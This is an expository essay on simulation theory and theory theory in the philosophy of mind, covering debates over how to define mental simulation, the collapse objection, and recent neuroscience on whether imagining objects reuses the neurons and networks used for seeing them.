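# Mental simulation and imagination: how we understand other minds by imagining them

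## How people understand other minds: theory, simulation and imagination

According to simulation theory, a view in the philosophy of mind and psychology, people often work out what someone else thinks, wants or will do by re-creating that person's mental states in their own minds and seeing what follows. According to its main rival, theory theory, this ability comes from a body of mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work.

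Philosophers usually call the ability to represent another person's mental states "mindreading". We usually use it to predict or explain what people do. "Folk psychology", "mentalizing" and "theory of mind" mean much the same thing, though "theory of mind" suggests that the ability depends on a theory, which is disputed. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Steve, who has just left his house. If we think Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local grocery store, we can explain why he left and predict where he is going. We can also plan around him, by meeting him at the store or preparing a surprise party while he is out. Steve is the target, the person whose mental states someone is trying to work out. His belief and desire are propositional attitudes, which are mental states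 directed at a proposition.

### Two ways to predict a move

Suppose a chess player has left a knight undefended and wonders whether her opponent will take it. Theory theorists think she answers by applying general principles about minds. One plausible principle is that a person who turns working eyes on an object in good conditions will see it. Another is that a person who wants some outcome, and believes that a certain action will bring it about, will decide on that action. Both hold only other things being equal. Her opponent is looking at the board, so he sees the knight. He wants to win material and believes that taking the knight will win some, so he will take it. She may be unaware of reasoning like this. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares the case with grammar. Speakers can tell a good sentence from a bad one although few could state the rules, and many cognitive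 scientists credit them with tacit knowledge of those rules.

If simulation theorists are right, she can instead imagine playing her opponent's side, take on his goals and his beliefs about the position, and let her own decision-making mechanism choose a move. The result is an imagined decision to take the knight, which she attributes to him. Simulation theorists consider this account more economical because she can use her own ability to make decisions, and so doesn't need to store a principle about how desires and beliefs lead to them. She has to know chess on either account, but the two sides disagree about whether she also has to know some psychology.

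Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of simulation theory, used an aeroplane in *Folk Psychology* to illustrate the contrast between theory and simulation. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from its specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. The second method still takes a little theory, since she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but she gets the answer mostly by watching the model.

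The engineer could in principle use either method in her head. She could memorise the textbook and calculate silently, or she could imagine the model in the wind tunnel. But an imagined plane has no behaviour of its own for her to observe. Stich and Nichols remark that unless stored information about planes guided her imagination, a successful prediction "would be magic".

Predicting people differs from predicting other things because the predictor also has a human mind. Stich and Nichols describe how she might use it. She disconnects her decision-making system from the systems that control action, so that it runs "off-line", and feeds it pretend beliefs and desires chosen to match the other person's. The resulting decision will often resemble the other person's if their decision-making systems are alike and the pretend beliefs and desires are close to the real ones. Much of the later debate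 is about how often these conditions fail.

Theory theorists agree that prediction draws on an internally represented body of information about psychological processes. Stich and Nichols allow, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, that some of this information may be wrong. Theory theorists disagree about where it comes from. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff developed the child-scientist version, in which children build their theory of mind the way scientists build theories, by collecting evidence, framing hypotheses and revising them. Alan Leslie and Peter Carruthers have defended the nativist version, in which the core of the theory is innate and matures as a module, a specialised mental system that deals only with mental states.

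### The false belief task

Much of the early evidence came from children. In a task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a puppet child called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the cupboard. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Five-year-olds say the box, while children of three to four name or point to the cupboard, where the chocolate actually is. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used what is now the best-known version, with two dolls called Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and the child has to say where Sally will look.

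Researchers built a false belief into the task because a child who assumed that everyone shares her view of the world could otherwise predict much behaviour correctly without understanding much about minds. Robert Gordon, one of the founders of simulation theory, calls this strategy "total projection", and in Maxi's case it gives the wrong answer. Gopnik and Wellman think that a child who passes has replaced her theory of the mind with a better one. The psychologist Paul Harris, a simulation theorist, thinks that her imagination has become more flexible, so that she can now pretend to be someone whose information differs from hers. Gordon and Alvin Goldman, another founder, also pointed to the finding of Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith that autistic children, who typically have difficulty with pretend play, make the same error as the younger children.

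Davies judged that both sides could give an acceptable account of these results, which seems right. Passing the task requires a child to set aside what she knows about the chocolate, and either a better theory or a better imagination would let her do that.

### Origins, and two ambitions

Simulation theorists have claimed several earlier thinkers as predecessors. Gordon traces the idea to David Hume (1739) and Adam Smith (1759) on sympathy, their word for coming to share another person's feelings. Goldman finds a precursor in Theodor Lipps, who gave an account of empathy, or *Einfühlung*, in 1903. Another predecessor is a tradition in the philosophy of history, from Wilhelm Dilthey to R. G. Collingwood, whose members doubted that the methods of natural science were enough to understand human action.

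The current debate began in 1986 with two papers. Gordon's "Folk Psychology as Simulation" starts with how we predict our own behavior. He asks himself what he would do now if he heard footsteps in the basement. He changes that one fact and keeps the rest of what he knows, including how unlikely the sound would be without an intruder and how awful an intruder would be. He then reaches an answer in the same way he would make a real decision. To predict someone else, he adds, we make "adjustments for relevant differences". Jane Heal's "Replication and Functionalism" (1986, reprinted in 2003) contrasts two strategies for understanding people. In the functional strategy, we treat others like stars or clouds, as complex objects whose hidden workings we have to guess from outside. In the replicative strategy, we reproduce the other person's thinking. Heal thinks this is a much more plausible account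 of what we do.

Goldman followed in 1989 with "Interpretation Psychologized", in which he argued that a simulation need not rest on a theory. If two people begin in the same or relevantly similar mental states and the same process operates in both, they will end in matching states, even if neither knows how the process works. He called this kind of simulation process-driven, as opposed to theory-driven.

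Goldman sees how people mindread as an empirical question about mechanisms. He thinks philosophers contribute to answering it as theoretical physicists contribute to physics, by constructing theories that experimenters can test. But Heal thinks at least part of the question is a priori, meaning that we can settle it by reflecting on our concepts, without experiments.

Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, resists the purely empirical reading because she worries that it leaves nothing to argue about. She imagines someone who can disconnect her own heart, feed it pretend inputs such as a climb up three flights of stairs, and so predict another person's pulse. Each feature of the heart, such as its size or the resilience of its muscle, would shape her predictions just as an axiom in a theory of hearts would. Davies had worked out a leading account of tacit knowledge, on which a person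 tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate inner element for each of its propositions and these elements interact causally in a pattern that mirrors the theory's logic. The heart meets that condition, and so does a mind running off-line, so on this account the simulator has a tacit theory of minds.

A stricter definition of a theory can block the argument. Stich and Nichols, for instance, require that the information be stored outside the decision-making system. Heal grants that this restores a dispute but doubts that it matters to any central question in the philosophy of mind. A psychologist may well reply that she wants to find out where the information is stored.

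Heal's own proposal concerns what people can do, whatever mechanism lets them do it. She argues that the ability to think about someone's thought is an extension of the ability to think about what that thought is about. She concedes that people may know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she denies that they have a theory from which they can derive where particular beliefs and a particular desire together will lead. To find that out, they have to think it through themselves, as the chess player has to think about the position on the board.

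Heal later named this shared thinking "co-cognition" and called it an a priori truth that thinking about others' thoughts requires co-cognition "in usual and central cases". Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, replied that the claim is too vague to assess as it stands. They describe Jack, an atheist who cannot make sense of any doctrine of Pam's New Age religion. Once told enough of her beliefs, he can still infer others by following the "if"s and "unless"es. Heal answered that Jack at least grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts and so co-cognises with her in a very thin sense. Nichols and Stich think that even thin co-cognition is not strictly necessary, and that the only true version of the thesis is one that nobody has ever denied. Their example counts against a strong version, but less against a claim about usual cases, since people seldom have to reason about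 beliefs that are gibberish to them.

### Kinds of imagining

All these writers rely on the word "imagine", which has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) distinguishes two of them, crediting Neil Van Leeuwen. Attitude imagining is taking a proposition to hold in an imagined situation without believing it. Imagistic imagining is representing something with mental imagery, in any of the senses. Someone who pictures King's College on fire, while treating the fire as fictional, does both. Someone who reads a news alert about a real fire there may picture the same flames and believe the report, so she has the imagery without the attitude. Whether anyone can have the attitude without imagery is more controversial.

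A second distinction is between imagining from the outside and imagining from the inside. Someone who imagines being Napoleon from the outside imagines a scenario in which they are Napoleon, perhaps as a small figure on a distant horse. Someone who imagines it from the inside also takes his perspective, with the battlefield spread out in front of them. Similarly, the chess player could picture her opponent frowning and reaching for his bishop, or she could imagine facing the board from his chair. Only imagining the board from his chair looks much like simulating him.

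Simulation theorists also distinguish two levels of simulation. High-level simulation is typically conscious and voluntary, as in the chess case. In low-level simulation, called mirroring, seeing signs of another person's state, such as a disgusted face, automatically activates the mechanism for that state in the observer. Spaulding observes in *Simulation Theory* that high-level simulation involves imagination in the conventional sense, and mirroring only in an unconventional one.

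Simulation and imagination overlap, but neither notion contains the other. The engineer imagines a wind tunnel, but she uses stored theory to work out what would happen in it. Mirroring, if it is simulation at all, happens without deliberate imagining. In the chess case, it is unclear whether the player imagines that the knight can be taken or that she believes it can. Davies prefers the first answer, because a mechanism that leads from imagined facts about the board to an imagined move need not embody any principles about belief. Heal objects that the player begins with a thought about what her opponent believes and ends with one about what he will do, so imagining the board can be only part of the process. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft go further and define one central form of imagination, which they call recreative, as the capacity to produce counterparts of other mental states. If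 they are right, high-level simulation is by nature a form of imagining, but it remains to be shown that imagination can copy beliefs, desires and decisions as it seems to copy sights and sounds.

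## What makes one mental state a simulation of another

If imagination produces counterparts of beliefs, desires and decisions, there should be a way to tell a counterpart from a state that merely happens to be similar. Simulation theorists need this distinction because a person who uses a theory to work out what someone else is thinking may also end up with similar thoughts.

*The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach 2008) uses a distinction from Goldman to explain why the computing sense of "simulation" doesn't help here. A program that simulates the weather contains descriptions of the atmosphere and derives later descriptions from earlier ones, perhaps by applying laws of physics. It represents a storm without anything in the computer resembling one. A scale model of the solar system resembles what it represents because its planets have the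 right relative sizes and orbits, so someone can use it to make predictions without a separate theory of how planets move. Goldman defines simulation theory in terms of this kind of replication. On his view, theory theorists describe people as doing something closer to running the weather program.

### From resemblance to reuse

On the simplest definition, a mental state M* is a simulation of a mental state M if M* resembles M in some significant respects. The two states might have similar contents, play similar roles in the mind, feel similar or involve similar brain activity. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa sees a yellow banana while Sam, who has no banana in front of him, visualises one. Sam's visual image resembles Lisa's visual experience, so the definition correctly counts it as a simulation of her experience. But resemblance is symmetric, so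 the definition also counts Lisa's experience as a simulation of Sam's image, which can't be right because she has only looked at a banana.

Goldman (2006) dealt with this by requiring M* to fulfil one of its own functions in resembling M. Plausibly, one function of visual imagery is to resemble seeing. Seeing doesn't have the function of resembling imagery, so the definition now works in only one direction.

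Susan Hurley, another philosopher sympathetic to simulation theory, objected in 2008 that theorising could also meet Goldman's conditions. If visualising worked like the weather program, with people producing images from a stored body of information about vision, the images would still resemble visual experiences and fulfil a function by doing so. Goldman's definition would therefore count them as simulations, even though they came from the kind of process that theory theorists propose.

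Hurley concluded, following a suggestion by Currie and Ravenscroft, that simulation is basically reuse. Her definition depends on separating cognitive processes from cognitive mechanisms. A process is an information-processing task considered apart from whatever carries it out, so a brain and a computer can carry out the same process, such as parsing a sentence. A mechanism is a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, that carries out the task. Someone uses a mechanism when it performs its primary function and reuses it when it performs some other function. On Hurley's definition, one mental state, M*, is a simulation of another, M, if M comes from the use of a certain type of mechanism and M* comes from the reuse of a mechanism of the same type. Lisa uses her visual mechanism to see the banana. If visualising draws on the visual system, as experiments suggest, Sam reuses his visual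 mechanism to imagine one.

The encyclopedia entry adds a character called Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who knows a great deal about vision and has an extremely powerful reasoning mechanism. She uses these to construct an image of a banana, without using her visual mechanism. Her image may be just like Sam's, but on Hurley's definition it is not a simulation of what Lisa sees.

Goldman replied in 2008 with a case of reuse without resemblance. Sam visualises the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at a banana. He is reusing the type of mechanism she is using, so Hurley would have to say that his image of the bridge simulates her experience of the banana.

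The obvious remedy is to require both resemblance and reuse. Currie and Ravenscroft had already proposed a mixed account, and Goldman later seems to have come round to one. Slightly condensed, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version says that M* is a simulation of M if and only if:

1. M and M* are both mental states.
2. M* resembles M in some significant respects.
3. The process that generates M uses a mechanism of type C.
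4. The process that generates M* reuses a mechanism of type C.

A simulated state is any state that stands in this relation to another, and a simulation process is any process that generates one in this way. The table applies all four definitions to the cases above, of which only the first should get a "yes".

| Is this a simulation? | Resemblance | Resemblance as a function | Reuse | Resemblance and reuse |
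|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam's image of a banana, of Lisa's experience of one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lisa's experience, of Sam's image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rosanna's image, of Lisa's experience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sam's image of the bridge, of Lisa's experience of a banana | No | No | Yes | No |

The combined definition also fits the idea of running a mechanism off-line. Frank is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer and believes he can buy one there, so he decides to go in. Someone at home imagines having the same desire and belief, runs her own decision-making mechanism on them, and reaches an imagined decision to go in. Her decision resembles Frank's and comes from the same type of mechanism, but she doesn't act on it because her mechanism is running off-line.

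Two of the definition's terms are still imprecise. Nobody has said exactly how much resemblance is significant, and the primary function of reasoning is harder to state than that of vision. People constantly reason about things they don't believe, for instance when they compare two courses of action and will take at most one. If this is part of what a reasoning mechanism is for, it is less clear that imagining Frank's situation puts the mechanism to a new use. Simulation theorists can reply that the imagined decision doesn't determine what the person at home will do. That is probably enough to show reuse, though the case then depends more on what happens to the output than on the reasoning itself.

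### Objections to the combined definition

Heal objects to the combined definition. Suppose people have two decision-making mechanisms that follow exactly the same logical principles. One takes real beliefs and desires and produces real decisions, while the other takes imagined beliefs and desires and produces imagined decisions. The person at home would then reach her imagined decision through a different mechanism from Frank's, so under the definition it would not be a simulation of his. Heal thinks it would still be one, and concludes that a definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms. She also doubts that brain research could easily settle how many mechanisms there are. If different brain areas turned out to be active in hypothetical and ordinary reasoning, she writes, this might be a difficulty for the off-line hypothesis, but it is very hard to say when two "cognitive structures"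 are the same one.

Defenders of the definition can reply that intuitions about the two-mechanism case are not firm enough to decide anything. Currie and Ravenscroft also argue for a single mechanism because it is more economical and explains why people who reason from imagined premises still draw on their real beliefs, as Gordon does with the footsteps in his basement. These are good reasons if simulation theory is a hypothesis about mechanisms, as Goldman thinks. He would have to give up a good deal of his theory if neuroscientists found a second mechanism. Heal's position would be unaffected either way, because her claim is about what people can do.

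Another objection is that the definition covers far too much. Suppose Napoleon visualised a red apple in 1815, and Angelina saw one yesterday. His image resembles her experience, and he produced it by reusing the type of mechanism that produced hers. Under the definition, his image was therefore a simulation of her experience, and of every other experience of a red apple, past, present or future.

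The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the definition with two replies. The first is that the result follows from the intuitive idea that visual images of red apples are, as a type, simulations of visual experiences of red apples. If so, each image is a simulation of each experience. This inference looks doubtful. Toy trains are models of trains, but it would be odd to call each toy train a model of every train. The second reply is better. "Simulation" is a technical term here, as "curved space" is in physics, and a technical term doesn't have to match ordinary usage so long as it is useful in building a theory. A simulation is linked to a particular person when the simulator then attributes the result to that person, which Napoleon did not do.

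This also explains why the definition does not mention mindreading. Simulation theorists claim both that simulated states exist and that they are central to understanding other people. The second claim requires the first, but simulated states could exist without playing any part in how people understand each other.

It is also unclear what sort of resemblance matters. Spaulding uses the philosopher Justin Fisher's (2006) distinction between concrete and abstract replication. A working model rocket concretely replicates a real one because it has the same kinds of parts in the same relations, and its value as a guide depends on getting those details right. A calculator adding 2 and 3 only abstractly replicates a person doing the sum. It reaches the same answer, but by different means and in a different kind of system, as would an abacus or a look-up table.

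Abstract replication is so common that theorising can involve it. Suppose someone knows that her friend likes parties, has had a hard week and has an invitation for Friday. She may conclude, purely from a theory of how people decide, that he will go. If he weighs the same considerations in the same way, her reasoning abstractly replicates his, but her prediction would have been just as good if he had reached his decision differently. Spaulding therefore limits simulation to concrete replication and adds that the success of a simulation must depend on the likeness.

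William Ramsey's baseball example (2010) is a harder case because the two people in it use the same kinds of mechanism. A spectator sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and that the pitcher has noticed. She attributes to the pitcher the belief that such runners are easy to throw out and the desire to throw them out, and predicts that he will throw to first. She has used her sight and reasoning much as he has used his. Ramsey denies that she has simulated him, since she has only used her abilities in the normal way to find out facts.

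Spaulding rules the case out with two more requirements. The simulating process has to run off-line, and its inputs and outputs have to be imaginative stand-ins for the target's states. The spectator's belief about the runner is an ordinary belief and doesn't stand in for anything. The combined definition rules the case out more simply, because the spectator uses her visual mechanism but does not reuse it. But Spaulding's requirements clarify what counts as reuse in cases where "primary function" is vague. Goldman accepts them only for high-level simulation, so whether mirroring meets the definition is a separate dispute.

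### The collapse objection

Defining simulation carefully would not achieve much if simulating were just another way of applying a theory. Daniel Dennett raised this worry in 1987. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind will learn little from it unless she knows a lot about suspension bridges. Dennett thought that imagining being another person likewise requires a theory of how people work. Robins develops this argument in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge* and concludes that simulation theory does collapse into theory theory.

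Goldman answered Dennett by distinguishing process-driven from theory-driven simulation. He accepted that imagining a bridge is theory-driven, but argued that anyone predicting a decision can run her own decision-making mechanism.

Theory theorists, among them Frank Jackson (1999), replied that the simulator still has to assume that her mind is similar to the target's. Otherwise she would have no reason to expect the simulation to work. Martin Davies and Tony Stone (2001) stated this assumption as the "Me-You Principle": other things being equal, if my mental life would be a certain way in certain circumstances, another person's would be that way too. This is a generalisation about minds, so it looks like a small piece of psychological theory.

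One answer is Goldman's, which requires the two people to be relevantly similar but does not require the simulator to believe that they are. A child who has never wondered whether other minds work like hers will still predict correctly if they do, just as people rely on memory without first adopting a theory that it is reliable. She may need to assume the similarity to justify her prediction, but not to make it. Many simulation theorists, including Goldman, Heal, and Currie and Ravenscroft, have been willing to grant some background theory of this kind anyway. This concedes little, since the Me-You Principle doesn't help a chess player work out what her opponent will do about the undefended knight.

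Heal's argument from the disconnected heart is more serious because it concerns the running of the process itself. If it succeeds, anyone who runs her own mind off-line has a tacit theory of minds, at least on Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Heal notices that this knowledge would be odd, since it could hardly be false if the inner heart or mind was like other people's, and nobody could forget part of it. She thinks this makes it a superior kind of tacit knowledge, though one could also take it as a sign that it isn't knowledge of a theory. Christopher Peacocke, and Davies and Stone, would exclude hearts by restricting tacit knowledge to systems that represent things. But a mind running off-line does represent things, so this restriction does not protect simulation theory from Heal's argument.

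Davies and Stone tried to save it another way. Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and also believes "not B", and he wants to know whether she believes A. They break his simulation into four stages:

1. Vincent notes Yvonne's beliefs: A or B, and not B.
2. He takes up the same thoughts himself: A or B, and not B.
3. He concludes: A.
4. He predicts that Yvonne believes A.

Vincent needs something like the Me-You Principle to get from stage 1 to stage 2, and from stage 3 to stage 4. But the simulation itself is the step from stage 2 to stage 3, and for that he needs only a rule of logic. The rule is about which propositions follow from which, not about how people tend to reason. So even if Vincent tacitly knows the rule, that doesn't give him a tacit theory of minds.

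Robins points out that this defence conflicts with Goldman's hope of doing without tacit theories altogether. She also argues that it fails when desires are involved. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, believes that she will go if it is sunny, and believes that it is sunny. Vincent can predict that she will go only if he keeps track of which of his inputs are beliefs and which are desires. If he started with a desire that it be sunny instead of the belief, he would get a different answer. Robins concludes that the inputs have to represent Yvonne's psychological states, so Vincent needs psychological knowledge after all.

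The zoo example shows that Vincent has to treat imagined beliefs and imagined desires differently, but it does not clearly show that he has to think of them *as* beliefs and desires. When Vincent plans his own day, his belief that it is sunny and his wish for sun affect his decision in different ways without his having to classify either one. Davies had suggested in 1994 that simulators have "pretend belief" and "pretend desire" states whose contents are only about the world. If so, these are different kinds of state, and Vincent need not describe the difference to himself. This reply assumes that people can have pretend desires as well as pretend beliefs, which is disputed.

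Another possible response is to reject the account of tacit knowledge. Currie and Ravenscroft say that if the account turns simulation into theory, that counts against the account. Goldman similarly thinks that there is a "tolerably clear contrast" between simulation and theory, and that any account which abolishes it is implausible. Robins objects that they offer no replacement, although the account is useful elsewhere. For example, it explains the difference between a reader who has memorised how to say each word beginning with "d" and one who tacitly knows a rule, because in the second reader a single inner state is responsible for all the "d" words. Psychologists can test which rules readers follow by asking them to pronounce invented words such as "gebic". This is a fair defence of the account for reading, but the account could still count too much as tacit knowledge when applied to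 hearts.

Bill Wringe (2009) accepts that simulation theory collapses into theory theory, but still prefers simulation theory as the deeper explanation. If simulation theory is true, theory theory is true as well, but theory theory could be true without simulation theory. Robins answers that any specific version of theory theory would be deeper than the general version in the same way. She agrees, though, that her argument doesn't show that Goldman's account is false, and that it may turn out to be the best of the alternatives.

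Much of the disagreement here is about how to use the word "theory", but whether people predict decisions with the same mechanism they use to make them is a factual question. Suppose a drug made someone reckless by altering that mechanism. If she predicts other people's choices by reusing it, she should also expect more reckless choices from them. If she consults information stored elsewhere, her predictions need not change. The collapse objection therefore counts against the claim that simulation involves no tacit theory in Davies's broad sense, but not against the claim that people reuse their own minds.

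### The proposal to drop the word

Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, argued that the word "simulation" is "quite useless", mainly because it covers two very different ways of using one's own mind to predict someone else's.

In one of them, a person actually puts herself in the target's situation. To find out how things will look to someone peering into an Ames room, which is built so that a dog can look larger than a man, she can look through the viewing window herself. Stich can predict what answer Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum himself. Nichols could find out how a psychoactive drug will affect Stich by taking it first. Stich and Nichols call this "actual-situation-simulation", and they think it is obvious that people sometimes do it.

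But people usually can't put themselves in the target's situation, for example when predicting how Martha will react to losing her house. For such cases simulation theorists propose off-line simulation, which Stich and Nichols rename "pretense-driven-off-line-simulation". This requires a way of generating the imagined states, mechanisms that will accept them, and a way of keeping the resulting decision from leading to action. Looking into a room or doing a sum requires none of these, so such examples aren't evidence that this kind of simulation exists.

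The word "simulation" can also apply to part of a process that is otherwise theoretical. Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols predicting whom Stich would believe to be president if Bill Clinton, then in office, died. Nichols might use a tacit theory of how people draw inferences, but he would also need to know whether Stich believes that Al Gore is the vice president. They have never discussed it, so he assumes that Stich shares his belief. Here too Nichols relies on being similar to his target, which is roughly how Heal had characterised simulation. If this counts as simulation, they conclude, simulation is everywhere and the category has no theoretical interest. Spaulding mentions that by 2003 they were calling for a moratorium on the term.

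Research on movement shows the same confusion. Many researchers believe that the brain contains a "forward model", which predicts the sensory effects of a movement before the real signals arrive, and they often describe it as simulating the body. Herschbach argues that it represents the body without replicating it, much as a weather program represents a storm. But its output resembles the sensory signals that arrive later, so it does replicate some of the brain's own states. Whether the model "simulates" therefore depends on what it is supposed to be simulating and on which sense of the word is meant.

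Stich and Nichols were right that people had used the term loosely, but the combined definition meets much of their complaint. Someone who looks into the Ames room or does the sum uses her mental mechanisms for their normal purposes, so she produces no simulated states. Nichols doesn't produce any either when he fills a gap with his own belief about Gore, because that is an ordinary belief. Visualising the banana and imagining Frank's decision still qualify as simulations, provided they reuse the mechanisms for seeing and deciding. But simulation theorists have to give up some of their favourite examples. Heal used the example of predicting someone's arithmetic, and Harris suggested that people predict which sentences others will find grammatical by consulting their own sense of grammar. Under the combined definition, neither is a simulation if the predictor just does the sum or reads the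 sentence.

Heal and her critics agree that the definition leaves another difficulty. Even if one mental mechanism can run on imagined inputs, it doesn't follow that others can. People might be able to simulate beliefs but not desires, or to draw inferences from imagined beliefs but not run their decision-making on them. Simulation theorists therefore have to make their case separately for each kind of state and each mechanism.

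## Imagination as the re-creation of mental states

Simulation theorists have better evidence of reuse for visual imagery than for any other kind of imagining, and some of them have modelled a general theory of imagination on it. In *Recreative Minds* (2002), Currie and Ravenscroft describe the recreative imagination as a capacity to have states that are not perceptions, beliefs, decisions or experiences of bodily movement, but are similar enough to replace them for certain purposes. On this view, someone who visualises the Statue of Liberty simulates seeing it, and someone who imagines that she is in New York simulates believing that she is. All imagining of this kind would then be simulation, even when the person is not trying to understand anyone else.

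### Supposing and enacting

Goldman reaches a very similar view by distinguishing two concepts of imagination. Kind's *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination* illustrates them with a child's soccer game. A parent can imagine that her son scored the winning goal, or that she is elated about it. Goldman calls this supposition-imagination, in which she entertains a hypothesis and need not see or feel anything. She can also imagine seeing the goal and being elated, and then she has something like a visual experience and a faint version of the elation. Goldman calls this enactment imagination, in which she tries to produce a chosen mental state, or something close to it, in her own mind.

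He tentatively suggests that supposing is a kind of enacting, so that to suppose that it is raining is to enact the belief that it is raining. Currie and Ravenscroft likewise treat supposing as a special sort of belief-like imagining. Simulation theorists have a reason to want this to be true, because the chess player has to take on her opponent's beliefs about the board and may do so without picturing anything. If supposing did not involve re-creating mental states, their theory would not cover much of what she does.

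The two accounts differ over emotion. Goldman thinks people can produce imaginative substitutes for fear and elation. Currie and Ravenscroft accept that there are pain-like and perception-like imaginings but deny that there are emotion-like ones. They think that if someone projects herself into a frightening situation and feels afraid, her fear is real.

Goldman also holds that imagination works by directing other systems. In his account, picturing a banana draws on the visual system, imagining a movement draws on the motor system, and imagining a decision draws on the systems for reasoning and deciding. This connects enactment with the definition of simulation as reuse. If imagination were self-contained and produced its own likenesses of seeing and deciding, these would be like Rosanna's image of a banana, which resembles a visual experience but isn't a simulation of one.

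It is not always obvious which mental system someone is using when they imagine something. In *The Heterogeneity of Experiential Imagination*, Dokic and Arcangeli consider someone who imagines playing Beethoven's Waldstein sonata. She will probably imagine seeing her fingers on the keys, feeling them move, and actively playing. But she could imagine the feeling without the playing, for instance by imagining that someone else is moving her limbs by remote control. Currie and Ravenscroft think that motor imagery is the counterpart of perceiving one's own movements, while Goldman thinks it is the counterpart of producing them, so they disagree about which mechanisms motor imagery reuses.

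### Older evidence on visual imagery

Some of the best-known evidence comes from people with neglect, who fail to notice things on one side, usually the left, after brain damage. In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two such patients in Milan to imagine standing in the cathedral square, facing the cathedral, and to describe the view. The patients mostly left out the buildings on their left. When they then imagined looking back across the square from the cathedral's entrance, they named buildings they had left out before and left out ones they had named, so they had not forgotten the buildings. Most researchers regard neglect as a disorder of attention rather than sight, so the result suggests that seeing and imagining have something in common, but it doesn't show that imagining uses the mechanisms of sight.

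Brain scans give more direct evidence that imagining involves vision. In one experiment covered by the review *Multivariate cross-classification*, Stokes and colleagues trained a program to tell whether a person was looking at an X or an O from activity in a visual area. The program could then tell which of the letters a person was imagining. However, *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* reports that the same visual region was active in seeing and imagining but represented partly different features of the objects in each case.

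Even a perfect match between brain scans of people seeing and imagining would not show that the two use the same neurons, according to Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*. Scans show which areas are active, and one area could contain separate circuits for seeing and imagining. Finding out requires recording from single neurons while a person does both.

### Single neurons and whole networks

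Wadia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, with epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 16 patients, they recorded 714 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, which people need for recognising objects. The patients looked at 500 images, and 456 of the neurons responded selectively to at least one of five categories: faces, plants, text, animals and objects.

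The team then worked out what these neurons encoded. They ran the images through AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects, and used its internal activity to give each image a position in a 50-dimensional space. Of the 456 neurons, 367 were "axis-tuned", meaning that each had a preferred direction in this space and fired in proportion to how far along it an image lay. For example, a hypothetical neuron whose axis ran from spiky to round shapes would fire weakly for a cactus and strongly for a ball.

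Six of the patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-tuned neurons recorded during this task, 43 (about 40%) became active again, along the same axes as before. A neuron that had responded strongly when a patient saw an object tended to respond strongly when the patient imagined it. The researchers could therefore reconstruct the imagined objects from the neurons' activity. When a reconstruction was wrong, it was often close, such as a pot in place of a teacup (Simons Foundation, *Seeing and Imagining Are Handled by the Same Brain Cells*, 2026).

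Fleming and Dijkstra point out that a code for visual features explained these neurons' activity better than a code for meanings, which suggests that the neurons were responding to something visual and not just to the thought of a teacup. They also think that 40% probably underestimates the overlap, partly because recordings from neurons are noisy.

In Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), Wadia describes imagining a familiar object as putting the visual system back into the state it was in when the person first looked at it, but the results support only a partial return to that state. More than half of the tuned neurons did not reactivate, some neurons were active only during imagery, and the researchers could easily tell from the activity whether a patient was seeing an object or imagining it. Wadia's team also interprets the results as evidence of a "generative model" in the brain, which can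 build a detailed picture from an abstract idea such as "flower". That fits Goldman's suggestion that imagination directs the visual system, although the researchers have not yet found the source of the signal that triggers the reactivation.

In *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks*, Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2026) looked at much more of the brain in much less detail. They scanned eight people in eight sessions each, for a total of more than 60 hours. The participants read prompts such as "Imagine an art studio" and had seven seconds to imagine each one before rating how vivid the sights and sounds were. The 200 prompts were divided equally among scenes, faces, other people's speech, inner speech and other sounds. After each session the participants answered more questions about what they had imagined, because a prompt such as "Imagine hearing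 a couple arguing" often made them picture the couple as well. In other tasks they looked at scenes and listened to speech. The researchers also mapped each person's brain networks separately, since averaging across people can blur neighbouring networks together.

In their preprint *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states*, Anderson, Salvo and colleagues (2025) found that imagining scenes activated part of the default network, which is also active when people remember the past or think about the future. Imagining speech activated the language network. Both networks lie in association cortex, which handles information not tied to any one sense. Activity during imagining and perceiving overlapped mainly within these networks, and much less in the visual and auditory areas next to them. This pattern appeared for scenes in six of the eight participants and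 for speech in all eight. Early visual areas responded when people looked at scenes, but the researchers did not see this response when people imagined them.

These results are compatible with the neuron recordings. The ventral temporal cortex comes late in visual processing, and Wadia's team did not record from the early visual areas. Anderson's team also found overlap in the ventral temporal cortex, towards the front, where the default network borders on the visual networks. The tasks also differed. The epilepsy patients imagined particular images they had seen, while someone who imagines a castle on a hill can choose its colour and where it stands. Anderson and colleagues note that their analysis could have missed early visual activity because such details varied from one trial to the next. Rodrigo Braga, the study's senior author, says in Northwestern University's *Imagination is more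 than sensory replay* that it refines rather than refutes the theory that imagery reactivates sensory areas.

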